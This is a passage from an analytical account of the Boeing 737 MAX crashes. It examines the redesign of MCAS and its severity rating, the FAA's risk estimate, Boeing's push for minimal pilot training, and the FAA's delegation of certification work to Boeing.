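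The judgment follows from one of the assumptions behind the original rating, that pilots would trim all the way back to neutral after each activation. Every activation would then start from neutral, like the first, so a pilot who could handle one could handle several, apart from getting tired.

The trouble begins if the pilot trims only part of the way back. Suppose the stabilizer starts at 4 units, MCAS moves it 2.5 degrees nose-down, and the pilot then trims back 1.5:

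1. The first activation takes the stabilizer to 1.5 units, and the pilot brings it back to 3.
2. The second takes it to 0.5, and the pilot brings it back to 2.
3. The third takes it to 0, the nose-down limit.

This pilot corrects after every activation and still loses control within about a minute. The same 1.5-degree correction would have more than offset an activation of the original MCAS, which could move the stabilizer only 0.6 degrees. The redesign therefore made repeated activations much more dangerous, even if a single one remained manageable.

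Each MCAS activation also takes up a pilot's attention. If there had been only one, both pilots of Lion Air flight 610 would have been free to work out what was wrong.

The KC-46 tanker's version of MCAS did not have this problem because it could move the stabilizer only once per activation. John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division, told Congress in 2019 that MCAS caused a dive when it "wasn't trimmed out, as we assumed it would be".

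### What the chief project engineer knew

Michael Teal, the chief project engineer of the 737 MAX, authorized the redesign. He was responsible for the aircraft's requirements, design, testing and certification. He confirmed to House committee staff in a May 2020 interview that when he approved MCAS, he had not known that it used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a pilot who took ten seconds to respond could lose the aircraft. He learned about the simulator run with the slow pilot response while preparing for the interview. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the 737 MAX program, had not known about that run either.

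Engineers reported to the heads of their own specialties rather than directly to Teal, who said that "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me". Nobody in his position could have known how every sensor on an airliner was connected. Senior engineers have to choose which systems to examine, and severity ratings are an obvious way to choose. A system rated "major" would probably not have stood out, so the people with the authority to reopen the rating had little reason to look at it.

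Teal defended himself by saying he had always known a runaway stabilizer would be catastrophic if pilots did not intervene. That is true of any 737, but the slow run raised the separate problem that a pilot might intervene too late. When the staff pressed him on whether the aircraft had been safe, Teal answered that Boeing had defined, delivered and certified it by following the process that determined it was safe. On that view, a mistaken rating is very hard to discover, because completing the process counts as the evidence that the rating was right.

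### The directive of November 2018

After the first crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November 2018, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Both referred pilots to the runaway-stabilizer checklist without mentioning MCAS. FAA engineers had named MCAS in a draft, but a manager told them at the last minute to remove it.

Stephen Dickson, who later became head of the FAA, explained that the name MCAS might have confused pilots in an emergency because it was missing from their documents. The FAA wanted crews to recognize a runaway stabilizer rather than troubleshoot MCAS. This makes some sense, because the cutout switches disconnect the stabilizer motor regardless of what is driving it.

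Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the House committee that the directive was "clearly insufficient". She argued that its list of nine possible symptoms, including the stick shaker and disagreeing airspeed displays, did not help pilots identify an MCAS failure. She also criticized the FAA for not requiring training.

The lack of training seems the stronger complaint, since reading about a failure is very different from practicing it with the stick shaker going. Boeing sent airlines a technical description of MCAS on 10 November, after many had asked for one, and newspapers were soon writing about it. The name had been public for four months by the second crash.

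The directive assumed, as the rating had, that pilots would recognize the failure and respond correctly. The first crash was evidence against this assumption, but people at Boeing and the FAA still used it to explain why the crash was less alarming than it looked. On 27 November, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that MCAS did not have a single point of failure, because the "trained pilot" was part of the system. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, later told House committee staff that the single sensor and the lack of a risk assessment for the redesign had not raised serious red flags for him. He reasoned that the cockpit's design relied on pilots to act.

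### The FAA's estimate of 15 more crashes

On 3 December 2018, the FAA finished estimating how many more crashes to expect. It used its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, which, according to the FAA's *TARAM Handbook*, is for safety problems in aircraft already in service. In outline, the method multiplies the fleet's future flight hours by the failure rate and by the share of failures that end in a crash.

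The FAA estimated that if Boeing did not fix MCAS, there would be 15.4 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, with more than 2,900 deaths. It assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, and that each crash would kill everyone on board and some people on the ground. It also assumed that 99 crews in 100 would follow the directive and react successfully within ten seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). House committee staff put the fleet's life at 30 years, while the Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives about 45, so the estimate amounts to one crash every two or three years.

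This estimate is hard to reconcile with a "major" rating. At nine hours a day, 4,800 aircraft would fly about 470 million hours in 30 years. The limit for catastrophic failures, one per billion flight hours, would allow about half a crash in that time, but the FAA expected 15. The rating made sense only if at most about one crew in 10,000 failed to recover, and the FAA was now assuming one in 100.

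The aircraft kept flying because the FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019 and the fleet was still small. If about 350 aircraft flew nine hours a day from December to July, they would fly roughly 770,000 hours, a tiny part of the lifetime total. The table shows how the risk changes with the share of crews that fail, assuming false readings occur at the rate the FAA's figures imply over 30 years.

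| Crews that fail to recover | Crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash before August 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.02% |
| 1 in 100 (FAA's assumption) | 15 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 22% |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 71% |

These figures are rough, but they show how much the risk depended on the pilots. Under the FAA's assumption, the chance of another crash before the fix was about 1 in 40, which is high for a known defect in an airliner, though officials might understandably accept it for a few months. If one crew in ten failed, the chance was more than 1 in 5.

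The FAA had little evidence for its assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail. By December 2018, two crews had faced the failure in service. One had crashed, and the other had the help of a third pilot. Neither crew had seen the directive, so it was fair to expect later crews to do better, but going from one in two to one in 100 is a lot to expect from a written notice. The ten-second limit was also questionable, because Boeing's own test pilot had taken longer than that in the simulator. The FAA had apparently never seen that result.

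The estimate went to a review board in the FAA's Seattle office on 11 December. It is unclear how much higher in the agency it went. Bahrami told House committee staff that he was not familiar with its details. In February 2019, he and other FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off", although their agency had predicted more than a dozen other crashes if Boeing did not change MCAS.

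An expert panel of the US National Academies later reviewed the FAA's method and made 13 recommendations for improving it. The FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 analysis with the panel, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

### From Boeing's letter to the grounding

The FAA began reviewing MCAS in January 2019. In a draft dated 8 February, its staff found that some of Boeing's assumptions could be improved but that Boeing had not breached the regulations. Boeing had reached the same conclusion the previous December, after listing the missing analyses and the outdated table. In a statement published by AJOT, *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*, the committee's senior Republicans also said that the FAA had followed its process but that the assumptions needed re-evaluating.

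Boeing may well have broken no rule, but a compliance review could not show whether the aircraft was safe to fly with the existing software, which was the urgent question in early 2019. Reviewers who started from the crash would have asked what rating the failure deserved now that one crew had been unable to recover from it.

Meanwhile, Boeing was rewriting the software, and the FAA had asked it to propose training for the new version. In its reply on 30 January 2019, Boeing recalled that it had originally left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and the list of differences from the previous 737, and wrote that the rationale for this "remains valid". It proposed the lowest of the FAA's five levels of training, which only requires pilots to read written material. In Boeing's view, the MCAS differences did not affect pilots' knowledge, skills or abilities, or flight safety.

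Boeing could argue that the new software would make MCAS much less dangerous, so pilots would need to know less about it. But Boeing was also defending its original omission of MCAS, three months after a crew that had never heard of the system lost control of an aircraft because of it.

The FAA official in charge of the training evaluation replied on 1 March that the lowest level is only for changes that pilots can forget about without any effect on safety, and doubted that MCAS qualified. The FAA still agreed to evaluate the proposal and set simulator tests for 13 March, but Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March.

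The next day, the FAA told foreign regulators that it had no data to justify action. By 12 March, China, Britain, France, Germany, Australia and several other countries had grounded the 737 MAX. That evening the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said the agency's review had found "no basis to order grounding the aircraft", and that other regulators had not supplied any data to justify doing so.

The FAA wanted evidence that the two crashes were connected before it would ground the aircraft. The other regulators considered two crashes of a new aircraft type within five months enough reason to ground it until someone could explain them.

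The FAA received the evidence on the morning of 13 March, when Boeing showed officials that the two aircraft had flown similar paths. Boeing also reported that a part found in the wreckage showed that the flaps had been up, the setting in which MCAS could activate. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon. No one died because of the three-day delay. The FAA's decision in December to keep the aircraft flying, on the assumption that 99 crews in 100 would cope, mattered more.

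## The promise that pilots would need no simulator training

Boeing's severity rating assumed that pilots could handle a false MCAS activation with the skills they already had. Boeing was also promising airlines that pilots of the previous generation, the 737 NG, could start flying the 737 MAX without simulator training. If someone at Boeing had shown that pilots needed to practice for an MCAS failure, the finding would have undermined both the rating and the promise.

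### What Level B training saved airlines

When a manufacturer changes an aircraft, the FAA decides how pilots of the older version must learn the differences. For the 737 MAX, the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group in Seattle made that decision, choosing from five levels of training.

| Level | How pilots learn the differences |
|---|---|
| A | By reading a manual or bulletin, with no test |
| B | By lecture, video or computer course, followed by a test |
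| C | By practicing on a device that reproduces particular systems |
| D | By practicing maneuvers on a more capable training device |
| E | In a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself |

Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that the 737 MAX program aimed for at most 16 hours of Level B training. The FAA later estimated that pilots could finish the course it approved in about two hours. Boeing did not intend to use a simulator or a simpler training device, so a requirement for training above Level B would have disrupted its plans.

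In January 2020 there were only 34 full-motion simulators for the 737 MAX in the world. American Airlines had one for its 4,200 737 pilots, and Southwest Airlines had three for nearly 10,000 pilots. At one three-hour session per pilot, with two pilots training at a time and each simulator running 20 hours a day, American would have needed about 315 days to train everyone and Southwest about 250, with no simulator time left for routine training. The shortage was worse at the start. In November 2017, six months after the aircraft entered service, one of Boeing's suppliers announced what it called the first full flight simulator for the 737 MAX.

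Airlines also wanted crews who could fly both versions. Leverkuhn, the head of the 737 MAX program, gave the example of a pilot who flies a 737 NG from Houston to Kansas City and then a 737 MAX to Detroit. Until all its pilots have been through simulator training, an airline has to track who can fly which version, and it is harder to replace a sick pilot or a broken aircraft at short notice.

### Competing with the A320neo

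Boeing had not originally planned to put new engines on the 737. In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines, and promised up to 15 percent better fuel efficiency. The next month James Albaugh, the head of Boeing's airliner division, told employees that it was hard to make a business case for putting new engines on the 737. He thought Boeing would probably bring out a new small airliner toward the end of the decade.

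That plan lasted about half a year. In the spring of 2011, the head of American Airlines phoned Boeing's chief executive, according to a New York Times account cited by House committee staff. American had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, but it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. In July it ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus and committed to 200 Boeing 737s, half of them with the new engines. Boeing launched the re-engined 737 on 30 August, with commitments from five airlines for 496 aircraft.

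An industry analyst estimated at the time that new engines would cost Boeing about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft. Keeping the 737 also let airlines use their 737 pilots, who would have had to qualify from scratch on a new type. Airbus was offering new engines on an aircraft that many crews already flew, and Boeing needed to offer something similar. A simulator requirement would have made Boeing's offer less attractive.

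### The Southwest contract

In December 2011 Boeing put the promise into a contract with Southwest, the first US customer for the 737 MAX. Boeing agreed to pay $1 million for each MAX it delivered if, for any reason, Southwest's pilots could not fly the MAX and the earlier 737 "interchangeably". If the FAA required more than 10 hours of training, or any training in a simulator, Boeing would also reimburse Southwest's direct training costs beyond the first 10 hours.

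House committee staff put Boeing's exposure at nearly $400 million. That fits Southwest's position in October 2019, when it had 34 MAX aircraft, 246 more on firm order and options on another 115. At $1 million each, those 395 aircraft come to $395 million. Southwest did not have to exercise its options, and without them the total is $280 million.

A simulator requirement might not have triggered the $1 million payments. Once Southwest's pilots had completed the simulator training, they might have been able to fly both versions interchangeably, and Boeing might have owed only the extra training costs. The committee's staff assumed that the full penalty would apply. They may be right, since the clause covered any reason that pilots couldn't fly both versions, and many would have waited months for a simulator session.

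Even $395 million was small compared with the profit Boeing could expect from the whole program. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each 737 MAX, so the penalty would have taken about 7 or 8 percent of the profit on a Southwest aircraft. At its peak Boeing built 52 aircraft a month, enough to earn $395 million in less than three weeks. Orders peaked at more than 5,000, which would bring in at least $60 billion at the same profit per aircraft.

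The Southwest contract probably doesn't explain Boeing's engineering decisions by itself. Leverkuhn and Teal, the chief project engineer, both said they took no part in negotiating it and were largely unaware of it.

They did know about the wider risk. In February 2015 Mark Forkner, the Boeing technical pilot who coordinated training requirements with the FAA, warned them both that anything above Level B would be "unrecoverable" for some early customers, because there were too few simulators. Leverkuhn later acknowledged that a requirement above Level B would have delayed the aircraft's entry into service and forced Boeing to compensate airlines in some way. A delay across many airlines could have cost Boeing far more than the penalty to one.

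### Selling Level B before the FAA had decided

Years before the FAA could rule on pilot training for the MAX, Boeing told customers that it would not exceed Level B. In March 2014, a slide in a Boeing sales presentation to Ethiopian Airlines described training as limited to Level B, with a small note that this was "pending 737 MAX certification". That month a senior Boeing employee, worried that some proposed new alerts might push training above Level B, wrote, "We told all our customers MAX will only require up to Level B."

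In July 2014 Boeing dropped the caveat and announced in a press release that 737 NG pilots "will not require a simulator course". The FAA had not agreed to this by April 2015, when an official at Rockwell Collins, an aviation supplier, asked the agency whether it had.

In May 2015 an official in the FAA's Seattle group wrote to colleagues that Level B training would probably be insufficient. The group listed six systems, not including MCAS, that might require more training, and believed one of them, direct lift control, would require a full flight simulator. After flight tests in 2016, the group told Boeing on 17 August that it had provisionally settled on Level B. House committee staff report that the FAA thought Boeing had resolved the agency's concerns. But the group did not know that Boeing had redesigned MCAS in March, so its decision is weak evidence that Level B was enough for the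 aircraft that airlines received.

Boeing has a reasonable defense. The Seattle group acknowledged that manufacturers commonly ask for minimal training because training costs their customers money, and a company can hardly spend five years designing an aircraft without a training target. Teal said that Level B was "a design objective" and that Boeing expected to get it if it followed its own process.

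Teal and Leverkuhn also argued that the goal was more about safety than money, because a pilot who flies both versions in a day should not have to keep remembering which one they are in. That is a good reason to make the two aircraft handle alike, but not to avoid training pilots in how the newer one can fail.

By 2016 Boeing had announced that pilots would need only Level B training, used that promise to sell aircraft and agreed to penalties if it failed to keep it. That September, Boeing gave its technical pilots an award for helping to develop the Level B course.

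Boeing kept defending Level B after the FAA approved it. In March 2017 Forkner told a colleague in sales that Boeing would go "face to face with any regulator" who tried to require a simulator. Aviation Week's *Boeing Fought Lion Air On Proposed MAX Simulator Training Requirement* reports that Lion Air was considering simulator training for its 737 MAX pilots in June and that Boeing opposed it. Forkner wrote to an airline that month that Boeing did not understand what a three-hour simulator session would achieve. House committee staff found that he talked one customer out of requiring simulator training.

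Lion Air flight 610 crashed 16 months later. A simulator session might not have prevented the crash, because a standard course was unlikely to include the failure of a system that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual.

### The meeting of May 2013

MCAS was a new automatic function, so it obviously threatened the goal of keeping pilot training at Level B. On 4 May 2013 Teal emailed senior engineers a list of 14 open issues, including the need to keep training to 16 hours of Level B or less. One of the concerns he gave was an autopilot change that MCAS had made necessary. Seven years later he told House committee staff that he did not recall MCAS ever being a concern for Level B.

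Later that month a group of Boeing employees met to discuss what to call MCAS. On 21 May they recorded in a Boeing tracking database that every "new buzzword" cost Boeing and the airlines money because it meant changes to manuals and training. They proposed looking into dropping the name MCAS and describing the function as "revised speed trim", after the 737's older speed trim system.

One of them summarized the outcome in an email on 7 June. If Boeing emphasized that MCAS was a new function, the employee wrote, "there may be greater certification and training impact". The group settled on a plan:

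1. Inside the company, Boeing would keep using the name MCAS.
2. Outside it, Boeing would describe MCAS as an addition to speed trim.
3. An authorized representative, acting for the FAA, would check that this was acceptable.
4. Boeing's presentation to the European regulator would be consistent with the same description.

The authorized representative agreed, and Boeing closed the item on 27 June. The group expected the plan to keep the name without adding work on training and maintenance manuals.

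The description had some basis. According to the June summary, as quoted in Aviation Week, Boeing had treated the MCAS on its 767 tanker as a similar, speed-trim type of function. MCAS was also technically part of the speed trim system on the 737 MAX. In 2012, Boeing had considered giving it a separate warning light, but dropped the idea because the existing speed trim light could cover it.

Indonesian investigators pointed out that MCAS moved the stabilizer faster than speed trim did, and that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake it for speed trim, as the captain of the flight from Denpasar did.

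In a September 2020 letter to the House committee, Boeing wrote that its employees had "repeatedly disclosed the existence of MCAS" to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers over many years, naming it and stating that it was new. Boeing also interpreted the 2013 record as a decision to keep using the name MCAS. Committee staff replied that Boeing had left out the second part of the plan, which covered what to say outside the company.

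Boeing's reply seems largely true, and the committee's staff accept that Boeing did not hide MCAS from regulators. But the employees in 2013 were deciding how much attention to draw to MCAS, not whether to keep it secret, and they recorded cost and training as their reasons. It is less clear how far the plan guided what Boeing later told the FAA. No senior officials attended the meeting, and Teal said he had not known about it.

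Boeing chose the original severity rating the year before the meeting, so the meeting cannot explain that choice. It may help explain why nobody reopened the rating after Boeing redesigned MCAS in 2016. To argue for a higher rating, an engineer would have had to present MCAS as powerful and unfamiliar, even though the agreed description presented it as an addition to something pilots already knew.

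### Features that put Level B at risk

The training goal also affected other equipment. An airliner normally measures its airspeed from the pressure of air entering small tubes near the nose. If these fail, a synthetic airspeed system can estimate airspeed from other data, including ground speed, wind and angle of attack. Boeing's 787 already had such a system, and some engineers wanted one on the 737 MAX.

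In February 2013 a Boeing technical pilot objected that synthetic airspeed would "drastically alter" the checklist for unreliable airspeed, parts of which pilots memorize, and would probably jeopardize the program's directive to keep training at Level B. If a new safety feature gave pilots a better way to handle an emergency, they would have to learn it, and that counted against the feature.

Boeing engineers tried again in March 2014, when they wrote a coordination sheet recommending synthetic airspeed for the 737 NG and 737 MAX at the next suitable software update. This was one of eight changes they proposed after a series of accidents in which pilots had lost control of Boeing aircraft. They noted that the 737 was the only Boeing model with no way to replace false air data on a display. They also warned that a false airspeed reading could keep the stick shaker going with no way to cancel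 it.

An engineer later complained internally that managers had rejected synthetic airspeed three times because of cost and training. The Seattle Times reported that Teal made the final decision for those reasons. Leverkuhn said he first heard of the proposal from press reports.

House committee staff suggest only that synthetic airspeed might have given the Lion Air pilots another clue that an angle-of-attack sensor had failed. That caution seems right, because synthetic airspeed depends on the angle of attack, the reading that was wrong, and it would not have stopped MCAS.

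Boeing did include the roll command alerting system, a set of new alerts for steep banking and other conditions. Here the training goal shaped the instructions for pilots. In July 2014 Forkner, who was working on the checklists, advised a colleague to take the path with the least risk to Level B. He suggested they "sell" a trimming technique as a very intuitive basic skill. The colleague feared that it was no longer intuitive for younger pilots and those who relied too much on automation.

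Forkner replied, "Probably true, but it's the box we're painted into with the Level B training ..." In the copy Boeing gave to Congress, he also called this "a bad excuse" and wrote that he was under pressure to comply. He added that Level B was only the manufacturer's minimum and that airlines could choose to train their pilots more thoroughly, as Lion Air was considering three years later.

The severity rating assumed that pilots would trim promptly and correctly. In 2014 a Boeing technical pilot accepted that some pilots probably lacked a trimming skill, but he planned to keep calling it intuitive because the alternative was more training. The technique in these emails was different from the one pilots needed against MCAS, but the reasoning is relevant to the rating.

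### The reversal of January 2020

On 7 January 2020, almost ten months after the FAA grounded the fleet, Boeing recommended simulator training for every 737 MAX pilot before the aircraft returned to service. Less than a year earlier, it had proposed training pilots on the revised MCAS with written material alone. By the end of the month, Boeing estimated the cost of the crisis at nearly $19 billion, about 48 times what it might have owed Southwest.

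Boeing attributed the change partly to test results. The New York Times reported that in recent simulator tests, pilots had not used the right procedures to handle emergencies.

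## What the FAA delegated to Boeing and what it was told

Boeing had commercial reasons to want a low severity rating for MCAS and little pilot training. Certification guards against such motives by having someone with no stake in the outcome review the manufacturer's work. On the 737 MAX, Boeing employees did most of the review, and the FAA staff who did the rest had incomplete information about MCAS.

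### How delegated certification works

The FAA has let others judge compliance on its behalf for more than 50 years. It used to appoint individual engineers, who worked for manufacturers or as independent consultants and had a regular contact at the agency. Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which the FAA created in 2005 and had fully introduced by 2009, gives this authority to companies instead. According to staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing paid and supervised about 1,500 authorized representatives and appointed them with little FAA involvement.

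An authorized representative examines evidence, such as a test report, and decides on the FAA's behalf whether it shows the design meets a particular rule. The FAA intended Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) for well-understood, low-risk designs, so that its own staff could concentrate on anything new or critical to safety. But in 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft.

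ODA also put Boeing managers and advisers between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly because the specialists had been getting too many inquiries. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, the international panel that examined the aircraft's flight controls, found that representatives could contact the FAA's Boeing office only to clarify technical points about an agreed way of showing compliance. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that engineers under the old one knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

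The FAA's Boeing office in Seattle had 45 staff when the panel reported in 2019. Of these, 24 were engineers and only six were senior engineers. There was about one engineer for every 60 representatives. Each of Boeing's five airliner programs had two technical staff, some of them new to the work. The same engineers had to supervise the representatives and do the certification work the FAA had kept.

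### Two safety assessments

Boeing wrote a certification plan for each part of the aircraft, setting out how it would show compliance. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 plans to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the aircraft was certified, it had delegated 79 of 91. The international panel observed that the FAA did not seem to delegate whole plans widely to other manufacturers, though the panel did not study them exhaustively.

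Two of the plans covered MCAS, one for the stabilizer and elevators and the other for the autopilot and flight control computers. Each included a system safety assessment, and the FAA at first kept the approval of both for itself. House committee staff, drawing on an NTSB specialist's report, give this sequence:

1. In April 2015 the FAA delegated several documents in the stabilizer plan but kept the safety assessment.
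2. In November 2016 Boeing submitted a revised stabilizer assessment. In December the FAA accepted it and delegated its approval to Boeing.
3. In January 2017 the FAA rejected the flight control computer assessment because some of the information needed correcting. At the same time, it delegated approval to Boeing once the final edits were complete.
4. On 8 March 2017 the FAA certified the aircraft.

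In the third step, the FAA found mistakes in a document and let Boeing decide whether it had fixed them. This may have been a sensible way to save time if the mistakes were trivial.

Boeing chose the "major" rating in 2012 and redesigned MCAS in March 2016. The FAA did not delegate approval of the two assessments to Boeing until months after the redesign, so delegation cannot explain why the rating was low or why the redesign did not raise it. By delegating, the FAA gave up a final review before certification.

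Even a final review of the safety assessment might not have helped. After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff reviewed the MCAS documents and found that Boeing's explanations were unclear and its revisions hard to trace. They concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood from the safety assessment how the whole system worked or how it connected to other systems.

### No issue paper on MCAS

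When a design raises an unusual certification question, the FAA can require an issue paper, which sets out the question and how to resolve it. The 737 MAX had 88 issue papers, including four on flight controls and two on software, but none about MCAS.

The international panel believed that the FAA would probably have required an issue paper if its technical staff had fully understood the system. Other automatic functions used the stabilizer to trim the aircraft, but MCAS used it to change how heavy the control column felt. The panel thought an issue paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators. The panel made this judgment after two crashes, so it may be too confident. Still, an engineer asked to examine a new use of the stabilizer would surely have wanted to know how far it could move and what would happen if it moved at the wrong time.

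A certification timeline compiled by the DOT Office of Inspector General (2020), the Transportation Department's watchdog, shows that in early briefings Boeing presented MCAS as a modification to the speed trim system that would activate only under limited conditions. The FAA therefore did not emphasize MCAS in its certification work. Boeing employees had agreed in 2013 to describe the system in much the same way. The claim about limited conditions was fair when MCAS needed a high G-force to activate, but it was out of date after March 2016.

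### Who knew about the redesign

Knowledge of the more powerful MCAS reached one part of the FAA and stopped there.

| FAA group | Its job on the 737 MAX | Knew of the redesign before the first crash? |
|---|---|---|
| Test pilots in the Seattle certification office | Checking how the aircraft handled in flight | Yes |
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Supervising Boeing's representatives and certification work | No |
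| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Deciding how much training pilots needed | No |

Boeing told the House committee that it had informed the FAA and foreign regulators "on numerous occasions" that MCAS had changed and now worked at low speeds. It added that FAA staff had watched the expanded system operate in flight tests. Boeing's presentation on the redesign included a plan for FAA pilots to try the new software in a simulator in June 2016 and in the air in July.

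This defense is partly right, because the test pilots did know and failed to tell their colleagues. But they were assessing how the aircraft handled. In a normal test flight, MCAS receives a correct sensor reading and works as designed, so a pilot has little reason to think about a false one. Engineers were responsible for analyzing failures, and they worked mainly from documents.

The international panel found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe MCAS's expansion to low speeds. Teal, the chief project engineer, told committee staff that a change to MCAS would have to go into the certification plans. According to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020), the inspector general concluded that Boeing had failed to report "the scope and potential safety impacts" of the changes.

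The Aircraft Evaluation Group relied on the old description when it let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. More broadly, the panel was concerned that, with the work divided this way, FAA pilots who worked on certification might not know enough about airline operations, and those who worked on training might not know enough about the design. No single FAA authority oversaw the whole certification.

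Some people inside Boeing had noticed that the FAA might not understand what Boeing was telling it. In February 2016 an authorized representative complained by email that some Boeing groups gave the FAA detailed plans for testing and others gave none. The representative called this a "crisis in confidence" and had "no confidence that the FAA is understanding what they are accepting".

In February 2021, the DOT Office of Inspector General followed its 2020 timeline with an audit of the FAA's guidance and processes. The audit found that limitations in these had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). The timeline had made no recommendations, but the audit made 14, and the FAA accepted all of them. The inspector general also noted that Boeing and the FAA had followed established processes, according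 to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*.

The inspector general may not have seen all the evidence. In a separate investigation based on whistleblowers' accounts, Senate Commerce Committee staff reported that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the review of the crashes.

### What representatives had to report

House committee staff found no evidence that the FAA ever learned the result of the slow simulator run, which Boeing's test pilot had judged "catastrophic". At least four authorized representatives had prepared, reviewed, approved or received copies of the coordination sheets that recorded it. The last of the six sheets dates from June 2018, more than a year after airlines began flying the aircraft and four months before the first crash. Boeing could find no record of sharing the sheets with the FAA.

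The representatives' duty was to judge whether the evidence in front of them showed compliance. No rule required them to report the result outside Boeing, even if they had read in an internal coordination sheet that a failure had proved catastrophic in a simulator and had approved the sheet.

The same gap affected the engineers' questions about MCAS. The authorized representative who asked about the single sensor and the engineer who asked about faulty readings both raised their questions only inside Boeing. The engineer advised the representatives and was therefore part of the channel between them and the FAA.

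The FAA's 24 engineers could not have kept up if every such question had gone to them, and a representative who got a reassuring answer from a colleague may honestly have thought there was nothing left to report. This excuse is weaker for the slow run, because that test result cast doubt on a rating the FAA was relying on.

A duty to report might not have been enough, though. In 2017 a representative knew that the alert that warns when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree did not work on most of the fleet, and did not tell the FAA. The alert was part of the approved design, so an aircraft without a working one did not match its certificate. DeFazio and Larsen, the House members who had led the investigation, wrote to the inspector general that Boeing kept building such aircraft and concealed the fault for more than a year, and asked him to review the FAA's failure to act.

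The FAA's draft review of February 2019, its first detailed analysis of MCAS, identified no "noncompliances". The agency never finished the review because it considered it "overtaken by events" after the second crash. House committee staff took the finding as evidence that the rules were inadequate. That seems a better reading than treating it as clearing Boeing, since Boeing could comply with the rules without reporting information they didn't require.

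### Pressure on the people doing the checking

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Of the more than 520 people who replied, 39 percent said they had experienced what they saw as possible undue pressure, most of them more than once, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Respondents mentioned heavy workloads, schedules and confusion about being both a company expert and an FAA representative.

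Only about a third of the representatives answered the survey, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. But even if nobody else felt pressure, the figure would still be about 200 people, or 13 percent of all representatives. The survey covered representatives across Boeing, and it does not show that anyone approved something they should have rejected. Asked about the survey in Congress, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, pointed out that 97 percent of respondents understood how to report undue pressure, though this is reassuring only if they also felt safe reporting it.

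By 2015 the FAA already had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing, mostly over failures to correct known problems or to report them promptly. Boeing settled them that December for $12 million, with up to $24 million more due if it broke the agreement. One of the terms was that the two most senior people in Boeing's ODA unit "will not advocate" for the company. The $12 million equaled about five hours of Boeing's gross profit in 2018, which was nearly $20 billion for the year.

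According to HSToday, Boeing later paid $1.21 million to settle two more cases in which the FAA alleged that the company had put undue pressure on members of its ODA unit or interfered with them. The problem seems to have continued, because the Senate Commerce Committee later noted in a report on whistleblowers' complaints that the FAA's Boeing office was still investigating undue pressure.

FAA employees felt pressure too. In a survey of the agency's aviation safety staff that ended in February 2020, 56 percent of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff replied. One respondent compared meetings with Boeing to arriving at "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". House committee staff also found that senior FAA managers had sometimes overruled the agency's own experts in Boeing's favor, including on the 737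 MAX's rudder cables. Moving work from Boeing to the FAA would not by itself have made that work independent of Boeing.

### The case for delegation

Regulators in other countries also delegate, because a manufacturer's engineers know the product best. The FAA would have needed a Boeing office more than 30 times larger to replace 1,500 representatives with its own staff, and it had trouble staffing the existing office. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported that the agency still struggled with limited engineering resources two years after the second crash.

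The safety record of US airlines, which defenders of the system also cite, is weaker evidence for ODA than it looks. US airlines had one passenger death in roughly 90 million flights from 2010 to 2018, but most airliners flying in those years had designs that the FAA certified before ODA was fully in place. The record also depends on pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers.

Closer FAA involvement does not guarantee a better result. Boeing's 787 used lithium batteries, which were new enough that the FAA set nine special conditions for them in 2007. The FAA grounded the aircraft in January 2013 after two battery failures. The NTSB found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire, and that the FAA had missed this when it reviewed the assessment. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, told senators in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's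 737 MAX* (2019) that the FAA had approved the assumptions about pilots on which Boeing based its MCAS ratings. Closer FAA review could therefore have missed the problem with MCAS too.

A committee set up by the Secretary of Transportation also doubted that a more demanding process would have helped. It asked experts whether the 737 MAX would have received more scrutiny, or been safer, if Boeing had certified it as a new aircraft instead of a version of the 737, and all of them said no. The committee delivered its report on 16 January 2020, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022).

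A Boeing engineer who had worked on the aircraft called this conclusion "utterly incorrect", because a new design would have had to meet safety rules that the 737 MAX could avoid. The committee wanted manufacturers to assess how several changes together affect a crew, and it found that communication had been fragmented in some cases. Its experts were also addressing the type of certificate, which is a separate question from who should do the checking.

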